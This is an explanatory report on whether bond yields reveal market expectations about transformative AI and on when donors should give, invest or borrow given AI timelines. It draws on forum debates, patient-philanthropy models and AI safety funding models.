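A danger that approached more slowly would give more warning, but the warnings might not raise yields. If the warnings were wars or mass unemployment, people might save more, which could lower yields just when the short seller needed them to rise.

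Commenters on the post also argued about what Covid shows. Some people on the Effective Altruism Forum were worried by late January 2020, but American share prices only started to crash on February 20. Some commenters saw this as a clear failure by investors. Others thought investors had been waiting for evidence of spread, noting that February 21 was the first day on which at least three countries outside China each reported ten or more new cases. The delay lasted weeks, and people who had bet on turmoil profited soon afterwards. Covid is a good precedent for an AI boom but a poor one for sudden extinction, because nearly everyone was still alive to trade when the pandemic became impossible to deny.

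Being right about Covid wasn't enough to predict interest rates. Yudkowsky doubted that anyone had foreseen the whole sequence of a crash, an even steeper recovery after the Federal Reserve stepped in, and then high inflation.

The Federal Reserve could also stop the AI trade from making money. The hedge fund trader who commented on the post argued that if speculators pushed yields up ten years before a boom, borrowing would become too expensive and the economy would weaken. The Fed would then cut short-term rates and, if necessary, buy bonds until yields came down. This is a good argument if only a small group of well-informed traders expects the boom. It is much weaker if ordinary households also expect to be rich and start spending accordingly, because demand would rise and cutting rates would cause inflation.

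### Too little money behind the belief

Another objection is that bond prices can't reflect a view on transformative AI because the people who set them have never seriously considered it. One early commenter on Halperin and colleagues' post suspected that a search of trading firms' internal messages would find almost nothing about AI timelines and interest rates.

The hedge fund trader broadly confirmed this, writing that in early 2023 nobody in the interest rate markets was discussing a huge AI-driven rise in growth, and that these markets rarely priced in even known events more than a year or two ahead. Another commenter said that Jane Street, a trading firm with many employees who read about AI risk, doesn't make bets on interest rates that take years to pay off. Many of the largest bondholders, such as banks and pension funds, hold bonds partly because regulations require it. A pension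 fund manager who thought the world might end by 2045 would still have to provide for pensions due after that.

Halperin and colleagues answered that some investors were thinking about advanced AI. Cathie Wood, who runs an investment firm, expected AGI within six to twelve years, and Masayoshi Son had raised $100 billion for SoftBank's Vision Fund on the premise that superintelligence would arrive by 2047.

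Carl Shulman, a researcher who has written about AI and investment, thought investors who expected advanced AI were too few to move bond yields. In a comment on Jakob's post, he wrote that he knew many investors who expected transformative AI soon, but they bought AI shares instead of betting on interest rates because shares paid better. They also liked cheap thirty-year mortgages. From talking to investors and reading what they wrote, he concluded that people who didn't expect explosive progress held most of the money in AI shares and the overwhelming majority of the money in bonds.

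Shulman therefore agrees with Chow and colleagues about what most investors believed. He disagrees about how much their belief is worth as evidence.

#### Whether this just denies market efficiency

One reader replied that the objection is merely a rejection of the efficient market hypothesis. A market isn't efficient if valuable information is public and nobody in the market has considered it. The commenters who raise the objection need to explain why professionals would leave so much money unclaimed.

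One possible explanation is that the trade is hard to profit from. If traders can't make money by correcting a wrong price, it may stay wrong for years, and they have good reason not to study AI timelines. The efficient market hypothesis would still hold in the sense that nobody can reliably beat the market, but the price wouldn't necessarily be a good forecast.

Halperin accepts part of this. In the Future of Life Institute's 2025 interview *What Markets Tell Us About AI Timelines (with Basil Halperin)*, he said there is good evidence that markets are worse at correcting mistakes when the correction takes a long time to pay. Four years before an American presidential election, for example, betting markets greatly overstate the chances of people who cannot win, because few bettors want to tie up their money for four years for a small profit. He finds market prices most reassuring about very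 short timelines, since markets are better at short horizons. But a short horizon also leaves very little time for other investors to be persuaded if the danger is extinction in three years.

#### How much a minority can move the price

Halperin also objects to treating prices as a vote. He says that a price reflects the views of the marginal trader, who is indifferent between buying and selling, and that well-informed people have the most reason to trade. Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, asked him to describe a world in which most hedge fund managers and billionaires do not believe AGI will arrive within thirty years, but prices imply that it will. Shah expected the sceptics, who have far more money, to take the other side of the believers' trades.

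Rough arithmetic supports Shah. Halperin himself describes asset prices as roughly an average of people's views, weighted by wealth and willingness to take risks. Suppose most investors see a 2% chance of extinction or abundance within ten years, while a minority sees a 50% chance. If the minority has 1% of the money and everyone is equally willing to take risks, the average is about 2.5%, which adds only five basis points to the ten-year yield. With 10% of the money, the minority would add half a percentage point, and it would need about half of all the money to add three points.

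Informed traders normally get round this problem by being right repeatedly. Each success gives them more money to trade with and attracts imitators, so a small group can end up setting prices. Another commenter, Marcel D, noted that this process fails if the only decisive event is the arrival of AGI. Investors who expect AGI can still profit from earlier advances in AI, as they have with AI shares, but those profits go into the bond market only if they choose to put them there.

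### What has changed by 2026

Investors are now thinking about AI, though it was reasonable to doubt this in January 2023. Strategists at large banks debate how much of the rise in yields comes from AI, and share prices react to AI news within a day. Roytburg (2026) reports in *AGI is here, Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang has declared* that shares in CoreWeave, a data centre company that depends heavily on OpenAI, rose by 15% in the first trading session after Huang called OpenAI's Astra model AGI, while Nvidia's fell by 2%. Halperin told Roytburg that the model had added little to real interest rates.

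Some people who expect advanced AI also have more money. Leopold Aschenbrenner, whose debates with Halperin inspired the forum post, started a hedge fund with Shulman. By the time of the Future of Life Institute interview, the fund had about $1.5 billion and had reportedly earned 47%. Aschenbrenner expects interest rates to rise as bond traders come to share his view. But even if he had bet the whole fund against Treasuries, the bet would have equaled only about 0.005% of the market.

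Despite this attention, people still disagree about how much AI will raise growth. Halperin said in the interview that banks' and consultancies' ten-year growth forecasts had hardly changed on average, though a few forecasters had become much more optimistic. According to Roytburg, a survey he helped run found that most groups, from the general public to AI researchers, expect AI to add about half a percentage point to annual growth, which would raise real rates only slightly. Halperin is considerably more optimistic about transformative AI than investors are, and now spends at least half his working time on the economics of AI.

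Moderate yields are therefore better evidence against explosive growth than they were in 2023. Investors have now heard the case for such growth, and anyone convinced by it could profit during the boom, but most of the money still isn't bet on it. Greater attention improves yields much less as evidence about extinction, because an investor who becomes convinced in 2026 that AI will kill everyone in 2030 still profits only if many others come to agree with her before then.

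## When a donor gains by investing instead of giving

Every donor has to choose between giving now and investing to give later. The usual argument for waiting is that money grows. At 5% a year after inflation, $1,000 becomes about $131,500 in a century, so a donor who cares as much about people in 2126 as about people today could apparently do far more good by leaving it invested. This strategy is called patient philanthropy, and the economist Philip Trammell has done the most to develop it.

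A donor gains by investing only if the investment grows faster than the cost of helping people. Trammell explained in *RPTP Is a Strong Reason to Consider Giving Later* (2018) that donors gain by waiting because investors are impatient. Suppose the interest rate is 7%, and investors discount their own future welfare by 2% a year merely because it comes later (this is their rate of pure time preference, or RPTP). They must then expect the cost of a given amount of welfare to rise by about 5% a year. A donor who doesn't share their impatience can invest at 7%, give next year and do about 2% more good, since the other 5% of the return only covers the higher cost.

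### Why a high return is not enough

AI could raise interest rates without making it any more worthwhile to wait. Waiting T years multiplies the donor's money by e^(rT), where r is the real interest rate. But the money is useful only if people survive, and with an annual extinction risk of δ the chance of that is e^(−δT). Each dollar also matters less to recipients who have become richer. If their consumption grows at a rate g, the value of a dollar to them shrinks by a factor of e^(−gT/σ). Compared with giving the money now, waiting is therefore worth

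e^(rT) × e^(−δT) × e^(−gT/σ)

Under the Ramsey rule, r = ρ + δ + g/σ. The δ and g/σ terms cancel out of the donor's gain from investing, leaving e^(ρT), so the donor benefits only from investors' impatience, ρ.

The table applies this to a twenty-year wait, with ρ = 1% and σ = 1. The numbers were calculated for this report and do not come from any of the papers.

| Case | Interest rate | What $1,000 grows to | Chance of survival | Value of a dollar to recipients (now = 1) | Value of waiting (giving now = 1) |
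|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% growth | 2% | $1,492 | 100% | 0.82 | 1.22 |
| 30% growth | 31% | $493,000 | 100% | 0.0025 | 1.22 |
| 1% growth, 10% annual risk of extinction | 12% | $11,023 | 14% | 0.82 | 1.22 |
| Bonds pay 2%, but growth turns out to be 30% | 2% | $1,492 | 100% | 0.0025 | 0.004 |

In the first three cases, the donor does 22% more good by waiting, whether her bonds pay 2% or 31%. In the second case, she has nearly half a million dollars to give away, but by then the recipients are about 400 times richer than they were.

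The fourth case is the danger for donors who think that bond investors have overlooked AI. The donor earns ordinary returns, but by the time she gives, AI has transformed the world and her money does less than half a percent of the good it could have done twenty years earlier. Waiting also does less good if bond investors have overlooked a risk of extinction. If bonds pay 2% and the true risk is 10% a year, the expected good from waiting is 0.17 times that from giving now.

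Even if investors judge the odds correctly, the gain of e^(ρT) is only an average. In the earlier example, investors saw an even chance that 30% growth would start in year 20, and a bond paying $100 in year 30 cost $28.95, so a donor who buys it multiplies her money by 3.45. If growth stays ordinary, waiting is worth 2.56 times as much as giving at the start. If the boom comes, waiting is worth only 0.14 times as much and will look like a mistake, even though the bond's price was fair. The average of the two outcomes is 1.35.

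A donor needs to know why real yields are high before deciding whether to wait. She gains nothing extra by waiting if yields rise because investors expect abundance or extinction, but she does gain if they rise because governments are selling more bonds or the term premium is larger, since neither makes recipients richer or less likely to survive. Most of the rise since 2021 seems to come from causes like these last two. With growth of 1% a year and no risk of extinction, waiting twenty years was worth about 0.75 times as much as giving immediately at the average twenty-year TIPS yield of 2021, and is worth about 1.53 times as much at the December 2026 yield.

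### Recipients, returns and opportunities

The gain from investing cancels out only if the recipients' consumption grows as fast as that of the people who set the interest rate, and it often grows more slowly. In *When should an effective altruist donate?*, the philosopher William MacAskill notes that real GDP per person had not risen since 1980 in the Central African Republic, Liberia or Niger. Some problems even grow with prosperity. For example, American farmers raised 1.8 billion animals for food in 1960 and 9.2 billion in 2015.

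If a boom pushed interest rates to 31% and left the recipients as poor as before, investing for twenty years and then giving would be worth 493 times as much as giving now. But other people would also be hundreds of times richer and could meet the same needs with a tiny fraction of their wealth, so the donor would gain much by waiting only if almost nobody else gave.

Donors have a reason to give sooner to poor people who can't borrow. A farmer who could earn 30% a year on fertiliser, but can't get a loan to buy it, gains much more from $100 today than from $107 next year. The Ramsey rule doesn't describe her, because it assumes people are content to lend at the market rate.

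Trammell accepts that this can make giving now better than giving in a few years, but points out that her income can't outgrow the world economy forever. In an 80,000 Hours interview, *Phil Trammell on how becoming a 'patient philanthropist'...* (Wiblin, Lempel and Harris, 2020), he calculated that even if poor countries catch up completely, after about 279 years a fund could do more good by giving to ordinary investors in rich countries than by giving to the world's poorest people today. By then those investors would be 250 times richer, but the fund, growing at 4.4% a year, would be 165,000 times larger. The calculation assumes that money would keep raising the welfare of people that rich, and it is little use to a donor who expects transformative AI this century.

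Investing in shares offers a quicker gain. *A Simple Case for Patient Philanthropy* compares the 5.2% a year that global shares have returned after inflation over the last 125 years with the 2.62% annual growth, over 35 years, in income at the world's tenth percentile. With σ = 1, a dollar invested for twenty years and then given would do about 1.64 times as much good as a dollar given now. However, GiveWell, which recommends cost-effective charities, sometimes assumes that the value of a dollar falls faster as people get richer, with a σ of about 0.63, which reduces the figure to 1.21.

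Part of the return on shares is also compensation for risk. Shares do worst in depressions, when recipients probably need help most, so a donor shouldn't count all of the extra return as a gain. The historical average return may be too high as well because, as Wiblin said in the interview, researchers often leave out stock markets that went to zero, such as Russia's.

Some giving opportunities disappear while a donor waits. A reader of Trammell's 2018 post quoted an account of a talk in which GiveWell's Elie Hassenfeld described childhood vaccination as the best charity of the 1960s. Donors have since paid for most of it, and the children who are still unvaccinated are very hard to reach. Adding iodine to salt has a similar history.

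The evidence on whether good opportunities are running out is mixed. According to a comment on *A Simple Case for Patient Philanthropy*, GiveWell had three charities in 2015 that it thought were five to ten times as effective as handing out cash, and by 2018 it had seven it rated at five to fifteen times. Trammell said in the 80,000 Hours interview that the estimated cost of saving a life had dropped from about $3,400 at one recommended charity to about $2,000 at another. But by December 2025 GiveWell's estimates were $3,000 to $5,500. These numbers also change when GiveWell changes its methods, so they are a poor guide to the trend.

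Donors who wait can also give with better knowledge, which Trammell considers one of the main reasons to wait. Two hundred years ago, for example, nobody could have known that bed nets prevent malaria. He excludes some kinds of giving from his argument, such as research and some recruitment of new donors. If $1 spent on recruitment now brings in $2 for the same cause within five years, it is a better investment than shares.

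### Patient and impatient funders

Other people's spending can change the best time to give. Trammell (2021), in *Dynamic public good provision under time preference heterogeneity*, models funders who support the same cause but discount the future at different rates. In the simplest cases, the less patient funders pay for everything early on, and the more patient ones spend nothing until later.

An example much simpler than Trammell's model shows why. Two funders support one programme for two decades, and money earns no interest. The value of each decade's work is the logarithm of their combined spending in that decade, so the first dollars in each decade do the most good. The impatient funder has $60 million and cares half as much about the second decade as about the first. The patient funder has $40 million and cares about both equally.

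If the patient funder saves everything, the impatient funder spends its $60 million in the first decade and the patient funder spends its $40 million in the second. If the patient funder instead commits $20 million to each decade, the impatient funder moves $13.3 million of its own money to the second, because it wants two thirds of all the money to go to the first. The totals become $66.7 million and $33.3 million, which the patient funder considers a worse split than the one it would get by saving everything.

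The same thing could happen if a law forced the patient funder to pay out a minimum every year, as American law requires of private foundations. Trammell discusses such rules and also finds that impatient funders have a "first-mover advantage", since they can spend early and rely on patient funders to pay for what comes later.

The gain from patience is largest for small funders. In Trammell's model, it typically grows without limit as the patient funder's share of the total budget shrinks. Suppose a large foundation earns 5% a year and spends 10% of its assets each year. After fifty years, its annual spending will have fallen to about 8% of its original level. A dollar saved by a small patient funder will have grown to about twelve dollars, and each of those will do about twelve times as much good as a dollar spent at the start, because other funders are spending so little. The saved dollar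 therefore does about 150 times as much good as it would have done at the start.

A patient funder who becomes rich enough can also influence when other funders spend. Trammell (2020) found in *Discounting for patient philanthropists*, an earlier version of the work, that such a funder often does best to invest everything until it can afford to subsidise the others' later spending, for instance by matching their future donations. He concluded that, on standard assumptions, patient philanthropists should invest most of their resources in most circumstances.

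In an early test of this advice, Trammell told Wiblin and colleagues that Covid probably didn't justify spending by patient donors, despite the damage it was doing. He expected most of the harm to come within a few years, and thought governments and impatient philanthropists would readily fund the response to that kind of emergency. He would rather save for crises with unusually long-lasting effects.

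The main weakness in the argument for investing is its assumption that other donors' funds will shrink over time. MacAskill reports that Americans have consistently given about 2% of GDP to charity, so total giving grows with the economy, and new donors replace those who have spent everything. If a cause is becoming popular, a donor who waits may find that others have already paid for the best work.

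Trammell answers that this reduces the value of waiting but doesn't reverse the conclusion. If there is a two-thirds chance that future donors will fully fund the cause, the value of a long-term fund falls to a third, which matters little if the fund has grown many times over. That answer is reasonable for a fund meant to last two centuries. But over a twenty-year wait, a donor's money grows only by a factor of 1.22, and a third of that is about 0.41, so she would do better to give now.

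### Objections to patient philanthropy

If investors aren't impatient, the gain from waiting in the first three cases disappears. Trammell called this the most likely way for his argument to fail, after a commenter pointed out that financial advisers never ask clients about their pure time preference. Some economists think apparent impatience is often uncertainty about whether a promised benefit will arrive. Trammell still thinks the evidence favours pure impatience on balance, and cites research in which it explains more of people's retirement saving than risk tolerance does.

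The gain is also small enough that modest losses matter. Trammell tentatively estimated in the 80,000 Hours interview that long-lived foundations lose their money or drift from their purpose at a rate of about 0.5% a year, which would halve the 22% gain.

In *Two arguments against patient philanthropy*, Bouchard (2025) imagines a donor with $10 billion. If she gives it to poor people now and they invest it at 7%, they will have $8.68 trillion in a century. They will have the same amount if she invests it herself at that rate and gives it to them then. So waiting can't be better for them, and if they would rather spend the money on food and medicine now, that probably benefits them more.

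Trammell replied in the comments that donors should do what is best for people and their descendants, which means being more patient than the people themselves would like. Bouchard asks whether the poor would want a foundation to take half their income and invest it for them for twenty years. The comparison isn't exact, since declining to give is different from taking. But Trammell's reply works only if recipients spend early because they are impatient, rather than because they have urgent needs, such as feeding hungry children.

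Bouchard also argues that saving a life may become much more expensive. At $5,500 per life, $10 billion saves about 1.8 million lives today. If the poorest countries are as rich in a century as the United States is now, saving a life there might cost $7.5 million, and the $8.68 trillion from investing that $10 billion would save only about 1.2 million.

The result depends on stopping after exactly a century. If the cost then rose by 2% a year while the money kept earning 7%, waiting ten more years would be enough to save more lives than giving now. Trammell makes the general point that his argument is compatible with giving now being better than giving in 100 years in particular. The calculation is just as sensitive to returns. At the 5.2% that shares have historically returned, the fund would save only about 210,000 lives after a century and would need roughly seventy more years to catch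 up with giving now.

Bouchard also objects that patient foundations would accumulate enormous power, and expects that governments would outlaw them. The philosopher David Thorstad, whom Bouchard cites, says most Western democracies already do. Trammell said in the interview that donors in the United States, Britain and most of the English-speaking world can set up charitable trusts without a minimum payout, so the legal objection doesn't apply everywhere. The political objection is harder to answer, but it applies mainly to funds that grow for centuries, and hardly at all to someone who holds back a modest sum for ten years.

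Individual donors who invest may end up keeping the money. MacAskill recommends a donor-advised fund, an account that gives the donor an immediate tax deduction and can pay out only to registered charities. This prevents her from spending the money on herself, but she may still change her mind about which charities deserve it.

### Borrowing to give now

A donor who thinks investors are underestimating AI is in the fourth case. Besides giving now instead of waiting, she could borrow while real rates are low and give that money away immediately, which Chow and colleagues called "impatient philanthropy" in 2023. This can be worthwhile even if yields never rise.

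Chow and colleagues advised donors to account for any gap between their own discount rate and the real rate at which they could borrow. They wrote that they were not asking philanthropists "to radically rethink their cost-benefit analyses," but that a donor with a higher discount rate because of her AI timelines might have reason to borrow.

The break-even condition implies that a donor with no pure time preference should borrow if the real interest rate is below δ + g/σ. Suppose a foundation can borrow for thirty years at one percentage point above the TIPS yield, or about 4.3% after inflation, and repays everything at the end. With σ = 1 and ordinary growth of 1%, the loan is worthwhile only if the risk of extinction is above 3.3% a year, which means a 28% chance within ten years or 63% within thirty. (A chance of abundance would count in much the same way.) In January 2023, before yields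 rose, the same foundation could have borrowed at about 2.4%, and a 34% chance within thirty years would have been enough.

Large foundations are best able to borrow on such terms. The Ford Foundation did so in 2020, when it sold $1 billion of thirty-year and fifty-year bonds to pay for extra grants during the pandemic. But a foundation with a large endowment can also give more by selling investments, without paying a lender. Borrowing is better only if the foundation expects those investments to earn more than the loan costs, which is a separate bet.

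Donors who will earn most of their money in the future have more use for a loan. When MacAskill wrote, members of Giving What We Can, who promise at least a tenth of their income to effective charities, had pledged more than $1.5 billion in lifetime donations. He points out that a loan would also keep them from breaking the pledge, since they would have to repay a bank. But banks don't accept such pledges as security, and a donor who mortgages her house instead could lose it if she is wrong about AI.

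## How much to give before advanced AI arrives

Suppose a donor expects AI to make her money useless, because everyone will be either very rich or dead. She wants to spend it before then but doesn't know the date. If she gives too slowly, some of the money will go to waste. If she gives it all now, she loses the investment returns and the chance to learn which charities are best. Donors and researchers have built several models to find a sensible rate of giving between these extremes.

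### Spreading gifts up to an unknown date

The simplest answer is in *Donation Timing Under Uncertainty About AI Timelines*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum. Its author had put money from a job at a tech startup into a donor-advised fund and now earned little, so the fund might be most of what they would ever give. They didn't know whether the effects of early gifts, which could compound, would outweigh the better information available for later ones. They therefore wanted to give the same amount every year until the singularity, after which money would no longer matter.

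Suppose a donor has $100,000 and thinks the singularity is either five or ten years away, with equal odds. If she knew it was five, she would give $20,000 a year, and if she knew it was ten, $10,000. Since she doesn't know, she puts half the money into each plan. She gives $15,000 a year for five years and then, if the singularity hasn't come, $5,000 a year for another five. If it comes after exactly five years, the $25,000 she hasn't yet given will be wasted.

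Under this method, a donor who considers a full range of possible arrival dates, with a median of seven years away, gives about 20% of the original fund in the first year and smaller amounts after that. Changing the shape of the distribution of dates made little difference in the two cases tested. The result depends much more on the simplifying assumptions that money earns no return before it is given and is worth nothing once advanced AI arrives.

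### Allowing for investment returns

A donor who funds health care in poor countries may care about the total good she does, rather than about giving equal amounts. The calculation below is original and much cruder than a full model. It assumes that a foundation is the only funder of a health programme, and that each year there is a 10% chance that AI arrives and makes further spending pointless, which means roughly even odds within seven years. The table shows the share of its remaining money that the foundation should spend each year.

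| How much less good another dollar does when yearly spending doubles | Investments earn 5% a year | Investments earn 15% | Investments earn 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 29% less | 15% | 5% | Nothing |
| 50% less | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| 75% less | 7.5% | 12.5% | 30% |

In the middle row, the investment return doesn't affect how much the foundation should spend. A higher return turns each dollar saved into more dollars later, but the foundation will then be spending more, so each of those dollars does less good. These two effects cancel, as they do for the average share price when σ is 1. The foundation should spend a fraction of its money each year equal to the yearly chance that the money becomes useless.

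High returns are a reason to save if the programme can use extra money almost as well as the first dollars, but a reason to spend sooner if it quickly runs out of good uses, because the foundation will then have more than it needs later. Even a donor who is sure that AI shares will rise sharply therefore needs to know how quickly extra money becomes less useful to the programme before deciding whether to wait.

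### Models of spending on AI safety

People who fund AI safety hope to change what happens when advanced AI arrives, so a model of their spending has to include how money affects the outcome. A very simple early model, also from the Effective Altruism Forum, assumes that making AGI safe takes an unknown amount of research and that AGI arrives at an unknown date. Once a decade, donors choose how much to spend on research and invest the rest. Everyone dies if donors haven't paid for enough research by the time AGI arrives, but if they have, they can spend any remaining money on other good things.

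If the median date for AGI is 2050, the best spending rate peaks at around 3% of capital a year. If the median is a hundred years away, donors should spend nothing on research for fifty years and about 1% a year after that. Even if the median is ten years away, the best rate is only 5% a year for the first decade, and 1 to 2% afterwards if AGI hasn't appeared.

These rates are low because the model assumes money keeps its value after AGI. It measures welfare in the good outcome by the logarithm of the remaining capital, so each dollar spent on safety lowers welfare in that outcome. In an earlier draft, which counted only the chance of extinction, donors spent a much larger share of their capital each decade, and sometimes all of it. Someone who thinks her savings won't matter in a world transformed by AI shouldn't put much weight on the 5%.

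A far more detailed model from late 2022 treats all the money for AI safety as a single fund of $4 billion. Each year the fund can buy research, buy influence over how companies develop AI, or stay invested. Doubling a year's research spending adds only 23% more research, so cramming the work into a few years wastes money. Buying influence too early also wastes money, because half of it fades in less than three years. As research and influence build up, the chance that AGI goes well rises slowly at first, then steeply, then slowly again. The user supplies about forty inputs, and a program searches for the spending schedule with the best chance of success.

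The table shows the average share of its capital that the fund should spend each year from 2022 to 2030. The figures in brackets show how much better the best schedule does than spending a constant 4% a year.

| How hard it is to make AGI safe | Median date 2030 | Median date 2040 | Median date 2050 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 25% (38% better) | 18% (18% better) | 15% (12% better) |
| Medium | 30% (39% better) | 12% (15% better) | 10% (12% better) |
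| Hard | 35% (12% better) | 6–8% (6% better) | 5–9% (2% better) |

(The write-up gives more than one figure for the last two cells in the bottom row.)

At the time, AI safety funders were spending at most 3% of their capital a year. The best spending schedule is usually 5 to 15% better than spending only the interest, so it would raise a 50% chance of success to roughly 53 to 58%.

The bottom row has the widest range because of the S-shaped curve. If safety is hard and AGI is near, the fund has no time to let its money grow. But if AGI is decades away, spending early would leave the fund on the flat bottom of the curve, so it does better to save until it can afford to reach the steep part.

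The model assumes that the money for AI safety grows by 20% a year at first, slowing towards 8.5%. If the money grows more slowly, the best spending rate falls, so in this model too, higher returns are a reason to spend sooner. The 20% is out of date. It came from the growth of effective altruist funding to $32.3 billion, of which $17 billion was the fortune of Sam Bankman-Fried, whose company FTX collapsed about a month after the estimate. Without his fortune, the same comparison gives growth of about 6% a year.

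The model's creators think its biggest weakness is that it leaves out research funded by other people. This omission has become more important since 2022, because the latest dispute about when to give is largely about how much others will give.

### MacAskill's case for waiting

William MacAskill made a case for waiting in a July 2026 podcast conversation with Tom Davidson, his colleague at Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI. According to Forethought's *Should Philanthropists Save Their Money for the Intelligence Explosion?*, both think philanthropists should spend most of their money during the intelligence explosion, a period in which AI systems take over AI research and rapidly improve one another. They described their research as early-stage.

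The argument starts from investment returns. A philanthropist who takes transformative AI seriously should expect to multiply her money by perhaps 10 to 100 times, and the market doesn't seem to have priced in such AI. Growing tenfold in five years, or a hundredfold in ten, takes a return of about 58% a year.

MacAskill and Davidson expect a period in which AI is already very capable but people can still influence how things turn out, and they expect money to be unusually powerful then. The even-spending model instead treats AGI as a deadline after which money is useless, and under that assumption high returns wouldn't help.

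One reason is that charities struggle to hire good people fast enough to grow. If AI systems can fully replace human workers, a donor can expand a project by paying for more computing time. She could have AI systems research biodefence, information security, AI interpretability (working out what goes on inside AI models) and neglected subjects such as population ethics. MacAskill suggests that she could even have "some aligned AI" run her foundation.

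Prices would also change. If thinking becomes cheap, things that are expensive today because they need skilled people will cost very little. MacAskill and Davidson expect a window of "crazy philanthropic bargains" for donors who adapt faster than large institutions. They also worry that only a small elite will be able to afford superintelligent medical, financial and strategic advice. Donors could pay to prevent that at the time, but hardly in advance.

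MacAskill wants donors to keep giving. He thinks there are now opportunities worth perhaps hundreds of millions of dollars a year, and that the best of them often prepare donors to give more and faster at the crucial time.

He and Davidson also raise problems with their own argument. New money may crowd out theirs, spending too much may attract grifters, and a richer world may offer worse opportunities. A donor's values may also drift during a long wait, though she could guard against this by irrevocably giving her money to an independent foundation with a binding constitution. MacAskill's deeper worry is that learning to give well at scale may require trying things in the real world one after another, which no amount of AI labour could speed up.

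MacAskill and Davidson think the case for waiting is much weaker for small donors, because someone with $50,000 can spend it all this year without running out of excellent projects, while a billionaire can't. In Trammell's model, small funders instead gain the most from waiting, because large funders run their money down. MacAskill and Davidson, by contrast, expect other donors' money to grow.

### How much AI money is coming

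The best-known estimate was published in May 2026 by Nan Ransohoff, who leads work on public goods at the payments company Stripe. *The third wave of American philanthropy* (Ransohoff 2026) valued the OpenAI Foundation's 26% stake in OpenAI at about $220 billion. Anthropic's seven founders had pledged to give away 80% of their wealth, and the company had promised to add to its employees' donations. The Next Web puts Ransohoff's total at roughly $370 billion. Giving away 10% of that each year would come to $37 billion.

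These sums rise and fall with share prices. In October the founders' pledge was worth almost $80 billion at the latest private price (Sataua 2026, *Anthropic's founders' 80% giving pledge could be worth nearly $80 billion*). A month later Anthropic went public at a valuation of $1.5 trillion, which made the same pledge worth $112 billion (Pollard 2026, *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall*). Anthropic also plans to put 5% of its shares, worth $75 billion at that price, into a new public benefit fund. The pledge, the fund and the OpenAI Foundation's stake at its May value total $407 billion, not counting anything from employees.

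It is much less certain when, or whether, donors will give this money away. As Canelakes (2026) points out in *'Voluntary, revocable'*, the founders' pledge is voluntary and they can revoke it. Many Anthropic employees can't sell or give away most of their shares until spring 2027. If the OpenAI Foundation gave away 10% of its stake each year, it would give $22 billion a year, but the plan the Associated Press (2026) covered in March was for $1 billion, less than half a percent of the stake.

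In Asterisk's *What should we do about all this AI money?*, a critic of big philanthropy says such estimates could be far too high or far too low. *Reflections on "third wave" philanthropy and a new generation of tech wealth* gives a range of $37 billion to $100 billion a year. The higher figure would be about a sixth of all American charitable spending.

Only part of the money will go to AI safety. Pollard found global health and animal welfare charities preparing for it too. According to Semafor's *Coefficient Giving's CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom*, Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), a grantmaker that supports all of these causes, is likely to be one of the two main channels for the money, alongside the OpenAI Foundation.

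### Manifund's reply

In a draft seen by Manifund, a platform that helps donors fund charitable projects, MacAskill estimated that a large donor might want to give 5% of her current philanthropic budget before the end of 2029. Carol N replied on Manifund's behalf in *Contra MacAskill on saving money for the intelligence explosion* (August 2026) that the figure should be more like 30 to 50%.

The table puts these figures and the earlier ones on a common scale, counting from August 2026 and excluding investment returns. It applies each yearly rate as if the donor were starting now.

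| Recommendation | Share of remaining money given each year | Share given by the end of 2029 |
|---|---|---|
| MacAskill's draft | 1.5% | 5% |
| Early AI safety model, AGI ten years away | 5% | 16% |
| Health foundation, 10% yearly chance of AI, middle row | 10% | 30% |
| Carol N | 10–18% | 30–50% |
| 2022 AI safety model, median date 2030 | 25–35% | 62–77% |

Carol N's range is therefore not extreme. A believer in short timelines who trusted the 2022 model would give considerably more.

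The reply mainly argues that charitable funding will grow faster than any investment in AI. Donors who expect the singularity by 2029 mostly hold AI shares already, not cash, and many of them have promised to give but can't sell yet. Carol N imagines a donor who could provide half of the funding this year by giving $1 billion. If the donor waits for her money to grow tenfold, the $100 billion a year in donations still to come will have grown tenfold too. Her $10 billion would then be about 1% of the trillion dollars given each year.

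The example assumes that a donor's impact is proportional to her share of the funding, as in the middle row of the health table, where another dollar does half as much good whenever total spending doubles. Under that assumption, the tenfold return doesn't affect the result, because it multiplies everyone else's money by ten as well as the donor's. All that matters is how much larger the coming donations are than today's, when valued at today's share prices.

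The numbers are exaggerated, though. If $1 billion is half of this year's funding, that funding must be for a narrow field such as AI safety, whereas $100 billion a year is the top of the range for all causes combined. If donors instead give $40 billion a year at today's share prices and a tenth of it goes to AI safety, the field would have $4 billion a year, compared with $2 billion this year in the example. Waiting would then do half as much good as giving now, instead of a fiftieth. Carol N's conclusion still holds, but the margin is small enough that other considerations could overturn it.

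### A tenfold return when funding grows twentyfold

Suppose a donor has $10 million for a cause that receives $1 billion a year. If she waits, her money grows to $100 million, but total funding grows to $20 billion a year, so her money falls from 1% of a year's funding to 0.5%. Whether she should wait depends on how quickly the benefit of each extra dollar falls as total funding grows. The figures below are this report's own calculations.

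| How much less good another dollar does when total funding doubles | Value of waiting (giving now = 1) |
|---|---|
| 29% less | 2.2 |
| 38% less | 1.2 |
| 43% less | 0.9 |
| 50% less | 0.5 |
| 75% less | 0.03 |

She breaks even by waiting if each doubling of total funding makes another dollar do about 41% less good. The 38% and 43% rows use the 2022 model's best guesses for research and for influence, so if these are right, it hardly matters whether she waits. But the guesses were rough, and for research the model's creators thought the right figure could be anywhere from about 24% to 46%, which is enough to make waiting clearly better or clearly worse.

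The table leaves out MacAskill's point that a dollar will buy much more once AI can do the work. Suppose it buys a hundred times as much research. This changes nothing in the 50% row, because everyone else's dollars also buy a hundred times as much, so the field already has far more research and the donor's contribution adds less value. The same cancellation weakened Decker's argument about better goods. But in the 38% row, this raises the value of waiting from 1.2 to about 4.9.

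MacAskill's claim about hiring therefore matters more than his claim about returns. If AI workers remove the main obstacle to spending a lot of money well, the good done by each extra dollar will fall more slowly than it does today as spending grows, which moves the donor towards the top of the table. His worry about learning in the real world moves her towards the bottom. Nobody has good evidence on this yet, because no charity has been able to replace most of its staff with AI.

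### What money can do before and during the explosion

Carol N shares the worry about real-world learning and thinks it favours giving now, because new organisations need time to work out what to do and to earn trust inside and outside the organisation, and donors need time to see which grants worked. MacAskill agrees that spending to prepare for later giving is often best, but Carol N thinks most ordinary giving already does this by building organisations that can use more money later.

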